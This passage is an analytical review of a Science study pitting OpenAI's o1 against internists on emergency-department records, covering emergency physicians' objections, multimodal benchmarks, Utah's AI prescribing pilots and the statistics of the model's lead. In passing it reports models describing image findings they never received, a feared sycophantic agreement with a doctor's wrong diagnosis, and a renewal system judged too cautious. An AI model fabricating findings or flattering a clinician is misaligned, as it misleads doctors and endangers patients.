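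The comparison with a human colleague is also too generous to the model. A colleague can examine the patient again and find something the first doctor missed, but a model reading the record relies on the first doctor's account of the examination. Later in the visit, the record also includes that doctor's conclusions, and the model may agree with them, particularly if it is as sycophantic as Manrai fears. It would then raise no flag, and a doctor with the wrong diagnosis might take that as confirmation.

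The timing of AI advice probably matters as well. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* (2026), an article on medical training, contrasts learners who consult AI before forming their own ideas with those who reason first and then use AI to challenge their conclusions. It suggests that consulting AI first may increase automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking, but it presents this as a concept and not an established effect. If this is right, an error flag shown after the doctor makes a diagnosis is safer than a list shown at triage, although triage is where o1 had its clearest advantage.

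Harrison's objection applies to both designs. He writes that the power to reject the AI's advice "is not, by itself, a safety system". A hospital also has to choose the tool, control changes to it, and notice when it starts to fail in ways that aren't obvious. Rodman accepts that no formal framework for accountability exists. So for now, "second opinion" is mostly a smaller claim than "replacement", with much better support. It could become a safe role if hospitals build those checks and if doctors act on the good flags and dismiss the bad ones. The *Science* experiment could not show whether doctors would do this, because none of the doctors in it received a flag.

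## The emergency physicians' case that this was not emergency medicine

Several emergency physicians had a more basic complaint, that the *Science* study had not tested their work. Kristen Panthagani made this case in the most detail, in youcanknowthings the day after the study was published. Jesse Pines, an emergency physician and *Forbes* contributor, wrote about the study there in May. PulseAugur's *AI models show promise in ER diagnosis but media misinterpretations cause concern*, an automated summary of the *Forbes* article, gives two objections, that the comparison doctors came from internal medicine and that the model did not have to deal with the fast-changing, face-to-face side of the job. Yash Chavda took up the argument in an editorial subtitled "The Patient Is Not a Prompt" in the July/August 2026 issue of *Common Sense*, the magazine of the American Academy of Emergency Medicine.

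Panthagani calls the result "an impressive feat for an AI model", and Chavda tells colleagues to take such studies seriously because the technology is improving quickly. Chavda also fears that hospital managers will misread these benchmarks and employ fewer doctors as a result. Emergency physicians have a stake in the outcome, and their professional bodies had already declared that AI should enhance clinical judgement, not replace it, as ACEP's *Leading EM Organizations Issue Consensus Statement on Artificial Intelligence in EM* (2026) reports. But the physicians' objections are mostly about the experiment's design, which anyone can check.

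### The comparison doctors were internists

Panthagani would not be surprised if an LLM beat a dermatologist on a neurosurgery exam, and doesn't think that would be very useful to know. Emergency physicians regularly see patients at triage and have much more practice than internists at listing possible diagnoses from very little information. She points out that the two internists trailed o1 at triage and after the emergency doctor's evaluation, the stages where emergency doctors usually take the lead. She says the model did no better than the internists at admission, a stage they handle all the time.

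The published scores partly fit this account. Against the better internist, o1's lead was nine patients at triage, eight after the emergency doctor's evaluation and two at admission. Against the other, it was 13, 15 and nine. The difference at admission was not statistically significant, but nine patients out of 76 is a noticeable gap, so the lead effectively disappeared only against the better internist.

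Another possible explanation for the smaller gap is that, by admission, the record included the hospital team's own assessment. When the diagnosis is nearly written in the record, most competent readers will find it, whatever their specialty. The gap might have shrunk in the same way if the comparison doctors had been emergency physicians.

The choice of patients probably helped the internists too. Everyone in the sample was admitted to a general medical ward or the medical intensive care unit, so most of the final diagnoses were conditions that internists treat. An emergency physician's experience with injuries, or with abdominal pain that needs surgery, would have been little help.

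An earlier study did use diagnoses made by doctors working in an emergency department. Chavda describes this 2024 paper by Hoppe and colleagues, whose title says that GPT-4 outperformed emergency department physicians in diagnostic accuracy. It covered 100 adults admitted to one hospital with internal medicine conditions. The researchers gave GPT-4 the emergency department history, medications and test results, then graded both its answer and the resident's original diagnosis against the diagnosis at discharge. Chavda objects that the resident had to keep the patient safe before anyone could know the final diagnosis, while the model only had to work out a diagnosis from the finished chart.

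That is a fair criticism, and residents are not fully trained emergency physicians. Still, the paper is a reason not to assume that emergency physicians would have beaten o1. Panthagani is right that the *Science* study provides no evidence that o1 is better than emergency physicians, but it provides no evidence that o1 is worse either.

### An emergency doctor looks for danger first

Panthagani was most frustrated by the idea that emergency doctors are trying to guess the final diagnosis. Her main goal with a new patient is to find out whether they have something that could kill them, so she puts life-threatening conditions on her list of possible diagnoses even when they are rare or unlikely. Chavda makes a similar point about treatment. Emergency doctors resuscitate a patient in shock before they know every cause, and they treat a dangerously high potassium level based on the heart tracing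 and the patient's condition, before the laboratory confirms it.

Panthagani uses the example of chest pain, and some made-up numbers show how the study's scoring could give a safe list a low score. Suppose ten patients arrive with chest pain and almost identical triage notes. Nine have acid reflux, and the tenth has an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery that can kill within hours. One doctor lists five dangerous causes for every patient: heart attack, aortic dissection, pulmonary embolism, collapsed lung and ruptured oesophagus. Another lists five common causes for every patient: acid reflux, a strained muscle, inflamed rib cartilage, anxiety and a viral chest infection. The first doctor's list includes the correct diagnosis for one patient, and the second doctor's includes it for nine.

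| List | Correct for the nine with reflux | Correct for the one with dissection | Study's measure | Dangerous diagnoses missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous causes | No | Yes | 10% | 0 of 1 |
| Common causes | Yes | No | 90% | 1 of 1 |

The doctor who names the common causes scores 90% but misses the only patient who might die, whom the other doctor catches despite scoring 10%.

Real lists are less extreme. The first doctor could replace the ruptured oesophagus with acid reflux and be right about all ten patients, because the study gave full marks for a correct diagnosis anywhere on the list. A five-item limit is a problem mainly when there are more than five plausible causes and the doctor has to choose between listing a likely one and a deadly one.

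The objection also applies less to this sample than to an ordinary waiting room. Most people with reflux go home, and the study included only patients whom the hospital admitted. Their final diagnoses were more likely to be serious, and so more likely to appear on a cautious doctor's list. If internists are less inclined than emergency physicians to list rare dangers, as Panthagani's argument implies, this habit can't explain much of o1's lead over the internists. It would become a bigger problem if researchers repeated the experiment with emergency physicians and kept the same scoring, because the most cautious doctors might score lowest.

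Brodeur and colleagues acknowledged that simple accuracy does not capture how much diagnoses differ in severity, so they counted cannot-miss diagnoses in the NEJM Healer experiment. They used 18 of its 20 cases because an earlier study had identified no such diagnoses for the other two.

The model included a median of 92% of the dangerous possibilities, which was not significantly more than the doctors included. The middle half of the cases ranged from 62% to 100%, so in some cases the model left out more than a third of these possibilities. With only 18 cases, the test could easily have missed a real difference in either direction.

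This is the closest the study came to measuring what Panthagani cares about, though the match is still loose. The cases were written for teaching, and an author who wants students to consider a dangerous condition will usually include the clues. The model was o1-preview, not the o1 used on the emergency records. Even the list of dangers came from internal medicine, since three internists had verified it. The result does not suggest that the model is worse than doctors at spotting danger, but it also does not show the large advantage the model had on other tasks.

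Tests have not settled how well models judge urgency. Chavda discusses a 2024 study by Williams and colleagues in which GPT-4 read the histories of pairs of emergency patients and picked the more acutely ill one 89% of the time, about as often as a doctor. Many of the pairs were easy, and accuracy fell to 83% after the researchers weighted them to match the mix in a real department. The human results came mainly from one resident. GPT-4 also read notes that doctors had written after triage, so it may have had information that the triage nurse lacked.

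*The Role of Large Language Models in Emergency Care* (2026), an abstract for an emergency medicine conference in May, reports results for five models on 12 simulated cases. GPT-5 was the strongest overall, and it performed as well or better as the cases became more complex. But every model except Claude 3.5, including GPT-5, tended to rate patients as less urgent than they were. The abstract does not give the size of the error, and 12 cases are very few, but it shows that a model can reason about a diagnosis better than the others and still underestimate how quickly someone needs help, which is Panthagani's concern about relying on accuracy alone.

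### What the record leaves out

According to Panthagani, the model was given the results of the emergency team's work. It did not decide whom to see first, interview or examine anyone, or choose the tests. Chavda makes the same point: "the physician must discover the information. The machine is handed it." A commenter on Panthagani's article at You Can Know Things, with nearly 20 years' experience in emergency and critical care, joked that the study had shown "an AI model of EM docs" beating internists, since emergency doctors had written the charts.

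Much of what a doctor sees and hears from a patient is missing from the chart. A heart rate of 110 could come from hurrying in from the car park or from internal bleeding, and a reader with only the number can't tell which. Two patients can both rate their pain as eight out of ten when one is chatting and the other can't keep still. If someone hesitates before explaining an injury, a doctor may ask again once the relatives have left the room, and the chart may contain only one of the two answers.

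The patient's record gives the examiner's conclusions from the physical examination. "Abdomen soft" means that somebody pressed on the abdomen and judged it to be soft, and the reader has to trust that judgement.

Emergency doctors also learn from how a patient responds to treatment. If breathing eases after an inhaler, asthma becomes more likely, and if blood pressure stays low after fluids, the doctor looks for another cause. The model could not suggest a treatment and see what happened. The study used each patient's record as it stood at three moments, so it included only responses that staff had already written down.

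Jasmeen Pombra, a hospital physician at Kaiser Permanente in California, told the medical publisher JMIR that AI cannot replace "clinical gestalt", the overall impression that doctors learn to form by "observing subtle signs" over years of practice. Chavda is more concerned that the model did not have to do the other work of a shift, such as phoning the family for more information, calming an agitated patient, arguing with a consultant or changing plans when someone suddenly got worse.

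Three of the experts who spoke to the Science Media Centre made similar points, although none is an emergency physician. Joseph Alderman, the anaesthetist, said that making diagnoses and treatment plans from written information is only a small part of most doctors' work. He added that the right treatment for one patient may be wrong for another with very similar medical facts. Gustavo Carneiro said that the study left out physical examination, real-time judgement, teamwork and responsibility for the outcome, among other things.

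Aldo Faisal objected that the model had "no imaging, no ECG, no patient in front of you". He also said the cases "were curated for teaching", which is true of several of the written cases but not of the 76 emergency records.

The best reply is that the internists had the same records as o1 and couldn't see the patients either, so the missing information does not explain why o1 did better. At triage, where its lead was widest, o1 had little more than a nurse's short note and some vital signs, so Chavda's description of its input as "a polished clinical summary" is not quite right.

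This reply defends the comparison, but the task still wasn't emergency medicine. A doctor at the bedside might have recovered much of the missing information within a minute or two, and the experiment could not measure the value of doing so. This limitation may not matter much for a second opinion, since the treating doctor can still examine the patient. It matters much more to anyone using the result to argue for fewer doctors.

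AI systems may also learn to gather the information themselves. Ezekiel Emanuel, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, expects them to outperform clinicians at this as well as at diagnosis (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*). The evidence so far is less encouraging. ChatGPT scored more than 95% on the US medical licensing exam, but in a study where chatbots had to interact with real people, they reached the right diagnosis in only 35% of cases (Salisbury, 2026, *AI medical chatbots*, a column in *The BMJ*).

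That result concerns members of the public using a chatbot, and a system that worked alongside a triage nurse might do much better. But it suggests that getting the right facts out of a person is a separate skill from reasoning about those facts. Sumant Ranji, who directs a centre for the study of diagnosis at the University of California, San Francisco, similarly thinks the real test for chatbots that deal directly with patients will be real-world triage, where he believes human clinicians are still ahead (UCSF CODEX, *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*).

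### Models that take images and sound

Software can already analyse some of what the record leaves out. EP Monthly's *Director's Corner*, a column for emergency physicians, describes specialised AI tools that screen incoming scans for bleeding in the skull and other urgent findings. Topol writes in *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation* that researchers have extensively assessed AI on virtually every type of medical image, including X-rays, ultrasound and ECGs. Chavda, who has to read many ECGs every shift, agrees that AI shows promise in finding blocked heart arteries on them and would welcome the help.

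Chavda is less impressed by a case that the *New York Times* reported in June 2026. A man went to an emergency department coughing blood and short of breath, mentioned that he had been exposed to wildfire smoke, and went home with an asthma inhaler. An AI system later flagged his ECG. His heart was pumping poorly, and he eventually needed a transplant. Chavda argues that one missed diagnosis does not show that AI is better than emergency physicians, and that a bedside ultrasound or other further tests would have prevented it.

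Both points are reasonable, but the software found a problem that the doctor missed. By Panthagani's own standard, a useful tool should catch a dangerous condition in someone who has been sent home.

Each of these tools does one narrow job. A general-purpose model would have to combine the picture with the patient's history. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Microsoft Research, tested how well six such models do this, using medical quiz questions that paired a short case description with one or more images. *Nature Medicine* published the work in June 2026, but the figures below are from the September 2025 preprint. Eric Horvitz co-wrote both this paper and the *Science* study.

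When the researchers removed the images, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on 743 NEJM questions, and from 86.6% to 82.9% on 1,141 questions from the medical journal *JAMA*. The smaller drop on the *JAMA* questions suggests that many of them hardly needed a picture. The team then chose 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer from the text alone. Each had five options, so random guessing would average 20%.

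In another test, the researchers swapped the picture in each of 40 questions for one that made a different option correct. The wording stayed the same, so a model could get the new answer only by using the new picture. The table shows the share of correct answers in these last two tests. It leaves out the sixth model, DeepSeek-VL2, which performed poorly throughout.

| Model | 175 questions, with picture | 175 questions, without picture | 40 questions, original picture | 40 questions, swapped picture |
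|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% | 80.8% | 47.5% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% | 76.7% | 52.5% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% | 71.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% | 36.7% | 41.7% |

Four of the five models scored well above 20% on questions that they should not have been able to answer without the missing images. Gu and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised some published questions or learned which answers tend to go with which wording. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually refused to answer without the image, which is what a doctor would want. The researchers checked the models' explanations by hand and found some that described features of images the models had never received.

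When the answer options were shuffled, GPT-5's score without pictures fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, while its score with pictures rose from 66.3% to 70.9%. This supports the idea that the model was using shortcuts.

The models were still using the pictures to some extent. GPT-5 scored almost 29 percentage points higher with the pictures than without them, and it found the new answer about half the time after a picture was swapped. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the replacement pictures may have been harder to interpret. The word "illusion" in the title is therefore a little strong, but a model that reports findings that aren't on a scan would be dangerous in an emergency department, especially if its explanation sounded convincing.

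One specialised system, MedVERSA, did much better than the general models at writing reports on chest X-rays. It scored 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the findings matched a radiologist's report, compared with 0.14 for GPT-5 and 0.15 for the older GPT-4o. Another system built for the task, MAIRA-2, did no better than the general models, scoring 0.13.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them. Even on the 175 difficult questions, GPT-5 scored 20 points higher than GPT-4o, so current models may well do considerably better. These figures are more useful for deciding how to test a model than for judging what today's models can do.

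A newer model with perfect scores on these tests would resolve Faisal's complaint about scans and ECGs, but only part of the wider objection. The tests used still images that somebody had already decided to take, with no sound and no video of a patient struggling to breathe. A model with a camera and microphone might detect pallor, distress or a hesitant voice, which researchers could test directly. It would still need somebody to press on the abdomen, and it would have to follow the patient long enough to see whether the treatment worked.

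### What would settle the dispute

A better experiment would give the same records to emergency physicians, internists and a current model at all three touchpoints. If Panthagani is right about specialty, the emergency physicians should do clearly better than the internists at triage but not at admission. If the model leads mostly because it handles limited information well, both groups of doctors should trail it at triage by about the same amount.

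The experiment would also need to measure how often each reader misses deadly diagnoses, as Panthagani proposes. Researchers could use the full record to decide which patients had a condition that needed urgent action, then count how often each reader's list left it out. They would also have to count false alarms, since a reader could avoid missing anything by suspecting every deadly condition in every patient. As Peter Brodeur notes in eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, unnecessary tests can do harm.

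Measuring how often the model misses dangerous conditions would take far more than 76 patients. If 20 of them had a dangerous condition and the model caught all 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%. With 300 such patients and no misses, the upper limit would be about 1%. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, an earlier study, also included too few emergencies, and its well-known 52% figure came from just four scenarios.

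The sample should also include patients the emergency department sent home. The *Science* study excluded them, yet a missed heart attack is probably most dangerous in a patient who has already gone home.

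## The case for using such systems sooner

Better experiments take time, and some commentators think the wait harms patients. David Reich, chief clinical officer of Mount Sinai Health System in New York, who had no part in the study, called the model "quite accurate, possibly ready for prime time" in the NPR report carried by Michigan Public. His position is more cautious than "prime time" alone suggests, because he also asked how hospitals could introduce the model "in ways that actually improve care" and described the paper as "a perfect call to action" for trials.

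Elizabeth Nolan Brown makes a more impatient case in the August/September 2026 issue of Reason, a libertarian magazine. Brown doubts that "robo-docs" will take over soon but argues that AI systems could do more to assist doctors, and perhaps improve patients' health, "if we let them". As examples of restrictions, Brown cites a Nevada ban on AI systems offering mental health care and an Illinois law against AI therapy, which would do little to stop emergency departments from using AI for second opinions on physical symptoms such as chest pain.

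Brown also cites a Mayo Clinic model that found pancreatic cancer on old scans an average of 475 days before doctors had. The result is impressive, but the model is a specialised image tool, so it is weak evidence about a chatbot like o1. Brown quotes o1's lead over doctors on the management cases in the *Science* study but leaves out the doctors who used GPT-4. Those doctors scored only seven points higher than doctors without it, and that comparison matters more to someone who wants AI to assist doctors.

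### Misdiagnosis and the shortage of doctors

The argument for using such systems sooner starts with the harm that misdiagnosis already causes. Manrai and Rodman cite an estimate that it kills or permanently disables 795,000 Americans each year. The estimate comes from a 2023 study led by David Newman-Toker of Johns Hopkins University, which gave a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. The researchers combined the number of people who get each disease with estimates of how often doctors miss it and how often a miss does serious harm, rather than counting individual patients.

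Even the low end of that range is a large number of people, but nobody knows what share of the harm a model would prevent. Preventing 1% would spare about 8,000 people a year, minus anyone hurt by false alarms and unnecessary tests.

Many people also struggle to see a doctor at all. Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, made this argument in its proposal to the state, attached to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). All but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. Medical Economics (2026) repeats a survey figure that the company uses, an average wait of about 26 days for a new patient's appointment in major US cities. Doctronic sells a product meant to address these problems, but state officials describe them similarly. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's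 Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, mentioned a shortage of workers, long waits and high prices in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

The access argument supports a different use of AI from the one in the *Science* study, whose patients were already under doctors' care in hospital. A second opinion doesn't shorten anyone's wait unless it also saves the doctor time. To help someone who has no doctor, a system has to do part of a doctor's job, and Manrai and Rodman say their results don't justify that.

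### The model was already old

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes about AI, pointed out that the model in the study was already old. When the study was published, o1 had been out for more than 16 months and o1-preview for more than 19. Brown describes o1 as "an older model since usurped by o3", and o3 was also out of date by the summer of 2026.

*Science* took almost nine months just to review and accept the paper. If testing and publication always take longer than a model stays current, a hospital that insists on published evidence about the latest model will never have that evidence. People who want hospitals to use AI sooner can reasonably treat the *Science* scores as a minimum for what current AI can do.

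This is probably right for diagnosis overall. It is less safe to assume for cannot-miss diagnoses, where o1-preview was not clearly better than GPT-4, or for urgency, which even GPT-5 tended to underestimate. Replacing models quickly also makes approval harder, since safety test results for one version may not hold for the next.

### Doctors and patients are not waiting

The Royal College of Physicians snapshot survey that Harrison cites went to 18,808 members and fellows in the UK in June 2025. Of the 571 who replied, 16% used AI in clinical practice every day, 15% used it every week, and 63% used it rarely or never. Only about 3% of those invited took part, so the results may overstate use if enthusiasts were more likely to reply. The term "AI tools" also covers software that reads scans or drafts letters.

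In the same survey, 69% of the 305 physicians who answered a question about which tools they used were using personal access to ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot for clinical questions. That is about 210 people, or 37% of the number who answered the question about frequency. Two-thirds of respondents had no access to training in AI tools, and 73% named the risk of error as a main concern. The college concluded that the National Health Service (NHS) was giving doctors approved tools too slowly.

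Family doctors are doing something similar. Clinical Services Journal's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* reports a poll of more than 2,100 UK GPs in which 28% said they used AI for work. More than half of these users, 15% of all the GPs, relied at least partly on tools they had found themselves.

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* found that 17% of US doctors used AI to help with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024, while 39% used it to summarise research and standards of care. The report's summary puts overall use at more than 80%, but this includes 9% who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered, and 72% named at least one use.

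Patients also bring AI into consultations. RTÉ's *Majority of doctors using AI in clinical practice* describes a survey of 516 doctors in Ireland, in which one in three had recently seen patients who came with AI-generated information. Graham Lord, who led a UK study of the public's use of chatbots, told Pharmacy Business that the result was "an unregulated AI-driven healthcare system running alongside the NHS". Lord was asking for more openness about safety and accountability, not faster adoption, but the observation supports both.

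If a hospital delays adopting an AI system, its doctors may go on asking a chatbot on their own phones, and nobody records which version they used, what answer they got or whether it was wrong. This seems the best argument for moving faster, because an approved tool could at least keep those records. It supports only supervised use, though, because a doctor who checks an idea with ChatGPT can still reject the answer.

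### What Utah has allowed

Utah is already testing systems that need less supervision. Under a 2024 law, Boyd's office can temporarily waive particular state rules while a company tests an AI product. Federal law does not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The programme has grown quickly. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists four AI pilots, and the State of Utah's slides for the medical licensing board, *Healthcare AI*, mention about 40 new proposals.

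Doctronic signed its agreement in October 2025. Its AI can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label, and the system checks a prescription database for anything more recent. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. If the answers fit the guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

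Nolla Health's acne pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further because no doctor has already decided that the patient needs the drug. Patients pay $4.99 a month, give their medical history and upload photos of their face in different lighting. The AI analyses the photos and chooses a treatment for mild to moderate acne. It can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, and a clinician takes over if the patient needs anything else or isn't improving. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla 12 months, says that the state is not endorsing the product, and forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm.

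In each pilot, doctors check less as the number of patients grows. The table shows which cases they review and includes a third pilot, in which Legion Health renews some psychiatric prescriptions.

| Pilot | Doctor reviews before issue | Doctor reviews after issue | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion, psychiatric renewals | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Samples, and audits after incidents |
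| Nolla, new acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | Up to about the 500th or 600th patient | Weekly sample |

Accounts of Nolla's middle stage differ slightly. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, writes that it ends at the 500th patient, while the company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that it covers roughly the next 500 patients.

Legion also has to reach a target rate of agreement with the reviewing clinicians before each change. The target is more than 98% in the first stage and 99% in the next, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Doctronic's plan lists agreement with doctors as a benchmark but gives no required rate.

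Doctronic's early results would have failed Legion's test. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over the first five months, the AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The doctors worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small.

The State of Utah slides are more positive, reporting that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, that the system was generally too cautious, and that most disagreements carried only mild risk. If doctors differ this often, a 98% target may be out of reach for any doctor or AI. It would be more useful to know how many disagreements could have hurt someone. The state has started an independent evaluation.

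### How much risk to accept in the meantime

In *Ostry dyżur z AI*, published in the Polish weekly *Polityka*, Rotkiewicz (2026) accepts that AI can diagnose more accurately than specialists and that crowded emergency departments would welcome the help. But Rotkiewicz warns that using it in practice could be like marketing a strong drug that nobody has fully tested.

The comparison with drugs is a good one, because a drug can work in the laboratory and still harm patients. Developers can also change a model after approval, which they cannot do with a pill. But regulators sometimes let patients with no other treatment have a drug before its trials finish, so the comparison doesn't rule out early use for people with no good alternative.

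Utah's stages look a little like the phases of a drug trial, but they have no comparison group and began with less evidence. Doctronic's proposal relied on a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The study compared diagnoses and treatment plans, which is a different task from renewing a prescription. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an analysis in *JAMA Health Forum*, praised the safeguards but pointed to the limited evidence before launch.

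John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without proper oversight by a doctor always put patients at risk. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that the pilot was safe because a doctor still reviewed every renewal. This is a fair defence of the first stage, but it does not answer the board's worry about what happens when that review ends.

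Other doctors think the danger is small. Lance Downing, a physician at Stanford, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that renewing prescriptions isn't "necessarily a risky or even impressive task". The risk depends on the drug, however. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* raises the problem of medicines whose doses need frequent adjustment. Doctronic's list of drugs includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms.

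If doctors find no serious errors in the first 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. If they find none in Nolla's first 100 patients, it could be as high as about 3%. Many people would accept a 3% chance of getting the wrong acne cream, since they can stop using it, but a 1.2% chance of a serious mistake with a blood thinner is much harder to defend.

Almost everyone in this dispute wants more evidence, but they disagree about how much risk patients should take while researchers collect it. Boyd told Managed Healthcare Executive that the state wanted innovators to be able to proceed "without waiting years and years" while it still managed safety. Part of the disagreement is about what to compare the AI with. Doctronic has in mind patients who can't get an appointment, run out of blood pressure pills and go without, while Whyte is thinking of patients whose doctors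 would otherwise make the decision. There are patients in both situations, and those who would go without have much more to gain from an imperfect system.

Emergency patients like those in the *Science* study are closer to Whyte's example. They already have a doctor, and a mistake may be impossible to undo, so Utah's experience with routine prescriptions is a weak precedent for letting AI act alone in emergency care. Using AI for a second opinion during a trial is easier to justify, because the doctor still examines the patient and makes the decision. Reich's comments support this use.

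## How large the model's advantage was

The value of a second opinion from o1 depends partly on how much better it did than the doctors. At triage, it listed the right diagnosis for nine more of the 76 patients than Physician 1, the better internist, and 13 more than Physician 2, or roughly one patient in eight and one in six. Those margins fit both Kristen Panthagani's description of o1 in youcanknowthings as "slightly more likely" to list the right diagnosis and Wei Xing's comment to the Science Media Centre that this was "a genuine gap".

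### What 76 patients can show

The scores would have been somewhat different with another 76 patients, even with the same readers. The table therefore gives approximate 95% confidence intervals for the triage scores. These are ranges calculated by a method that captures the true long-run score about 95% of the time. They use Wilson's formula, which works well for percentages from small samples.

| Reader | Score at triage | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
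|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67.1% (51 of 76) | 56% to 77% |
| Physician 1 | 55.3% (42 of 76) | 44% to 66% |
| Physician 2 | 50.0% (38 of 76) | 39% to 61% |

The large overlap between the intervals doesn't by itself mean that o1's lead was luck. If each reader had seen a separate group of patients, o1's 12-point lead over Physician 1 would have an interval from about −4 to 27 points, and its 17-point lead over Physician 2 would have one from about 2 to 33 points.

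In fact the readers all saw the same patients, so this calculation throws information away. Some patients are easy enough for everyone to get right, and others have a condition that nobody could guess from a nurse's note. Neither kind helps show which reader is better, so a paired test uses only the patients whom one reader got right and the other got wrong. McNemar's test, the standard paired test for yes-or-no results, checks whether those patients split between the two readers more unevenly than coin tosses would be likely to produce.

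The test needs the number of patients o1 got right and the internist got wrong, and the number the internist got right and o1 got wrong. The main text of the *Science* paper gives only the totals, so for Physician 1 any pair of numbers in which the first is nine larger would fit. The table shows how much the P value depends on which pair is used. A P value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two readers were equally good, and researchers usually call a result significant when its P value is below 0.05.

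| o1 right, Physician 1 wrong | Physician 1 right, o1 wrong | P value (exact McNemar's test) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 13 | 4 | 0.049 |
| 20 | 11 | 0.15 |
| 34 | 25 | 0.30 |

By this test, o1's lead over Physician 1 is significant only if o1 missed no more than four of the patients Physician 1 diagnosed correctly. Its lead over Physician 2 would still be significant with 12 such patients. Brodeur and colleagues published a similar breakdown for the NEJM cases, where o1-preview did better than GPT-4 on 17 of 70, worse on five and the same on the rest. That breakdown would be more useful for the emergency patients.

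For the emergency patients, the researchers instead used a mixed-effects logistic regression. Such a model typically allows for some patients being harder than others, so it also benefits from the pairing. The differences were significant only at the first two touchpoints, and the main text gives no exact P values. The researchers write that o1 "performed nominally better than or on par with" the two internists and GPT-4o at each touchpoint. "Nominally" means that its score was higher, whether or not chance could explain the difference. The preprint used "better" without "nominally" and reported no significance test for this experiment. The published sentence also doesn't specify which comparisons were significant, and the one with Physician 1 is more likely to have fallen short of significance.

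Luck in the choice of doctors is a bigger problem than luck in the choice of patients, because there were only two doctors. A textbook calculation from their triage scores would put the average internist anywhere between 19% and 86%. That range is implausibly wide, but two doctors are too few to show much about how doctors vary. At the emergency doctor's evaluation and at admission, their scores differed by seven patients, nearly as many as separated o1 from Physician 1 at triage. A third internist might have matched o1 or scored below both colleagues.

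The model also answered only once for each patient, although a language model can produce different lists on different runs. The data therefore support the claim that o1 did better than these two internists at triage, but they are much weaker evidence of how large its lead is over internists in general. That lead could be small or well above 12 points.

### Long lists and lenient marking

In the paper, o1-preview scored 89% on the Grey Matters management cases, against 34% for doctors with conventional resources. Allen Li, the physician who writes as allenlimd, thinks the 89%, the most quoted number in the paper, is the least reliable one. In a letter to *Science*, Li argues that the marking scheme gives the most points to whoever lists the most things.

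Li gives the example of a question about a patient who is losing weight without trying. The question offers 19 points across 22 items, and a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, the same as asking whether the patient has enough to eat. No item subtracts points. A doctor who named six well-chosen one-point items would get 32% of the marks, and a model that named everything would get all of them. Li acknowledges that a question about antibiotics gives zero for clinically wrong choices, but even there a wrong answer doesn't lower the score.

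The objection also applies to the NEJM cases, where o1-preview proposed tests as well as diagnoses. For a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, it listed more than 30 tests and consultations, including a bone marrow biopsy. The graders called this plan "helpful", one step below the top mark. The full plan, included in the preprint, is a little more sensible than Li makes it sound, because o1-preview named Crohn's as the most likely diagnosis and suggested the biopsy only "if indicated".

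Another example in the preprint supports Li better. A patient was losing phosphate because of a tumour, and the patient's doctors found it with two laboratory measurements and a specialised scan. The model got full marks for a plan that included all three, but also a test for coeliac disease, several other scans, a genetic panel and a possible bone biopsy. The finding that o1-preview chose the correct test in 87.5% of cases therefore means that the right test was somewhere in its plan.

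Chance is unlikely to explain o1-preview's lead over doctors on the management cases, which the statistical model estimated at 48 percentage points, with an interval from 38 to 59, though from only five cases. Fluency alone doesn't explain it either, since GPT-4 scored 42% under the same scheme. But if o1-preview also wrote longer answers than GPT-4, length could explain part of its lead over both GPT-4 and the doctors. A follow-up study could test this by giving o1-preview and the doctors the same word limit and deducting marks for needless tests. Until then, the scores of 89% and 34% are good evidence that o1-preview leaves less out than doctors do, but not that it would manage patients better.

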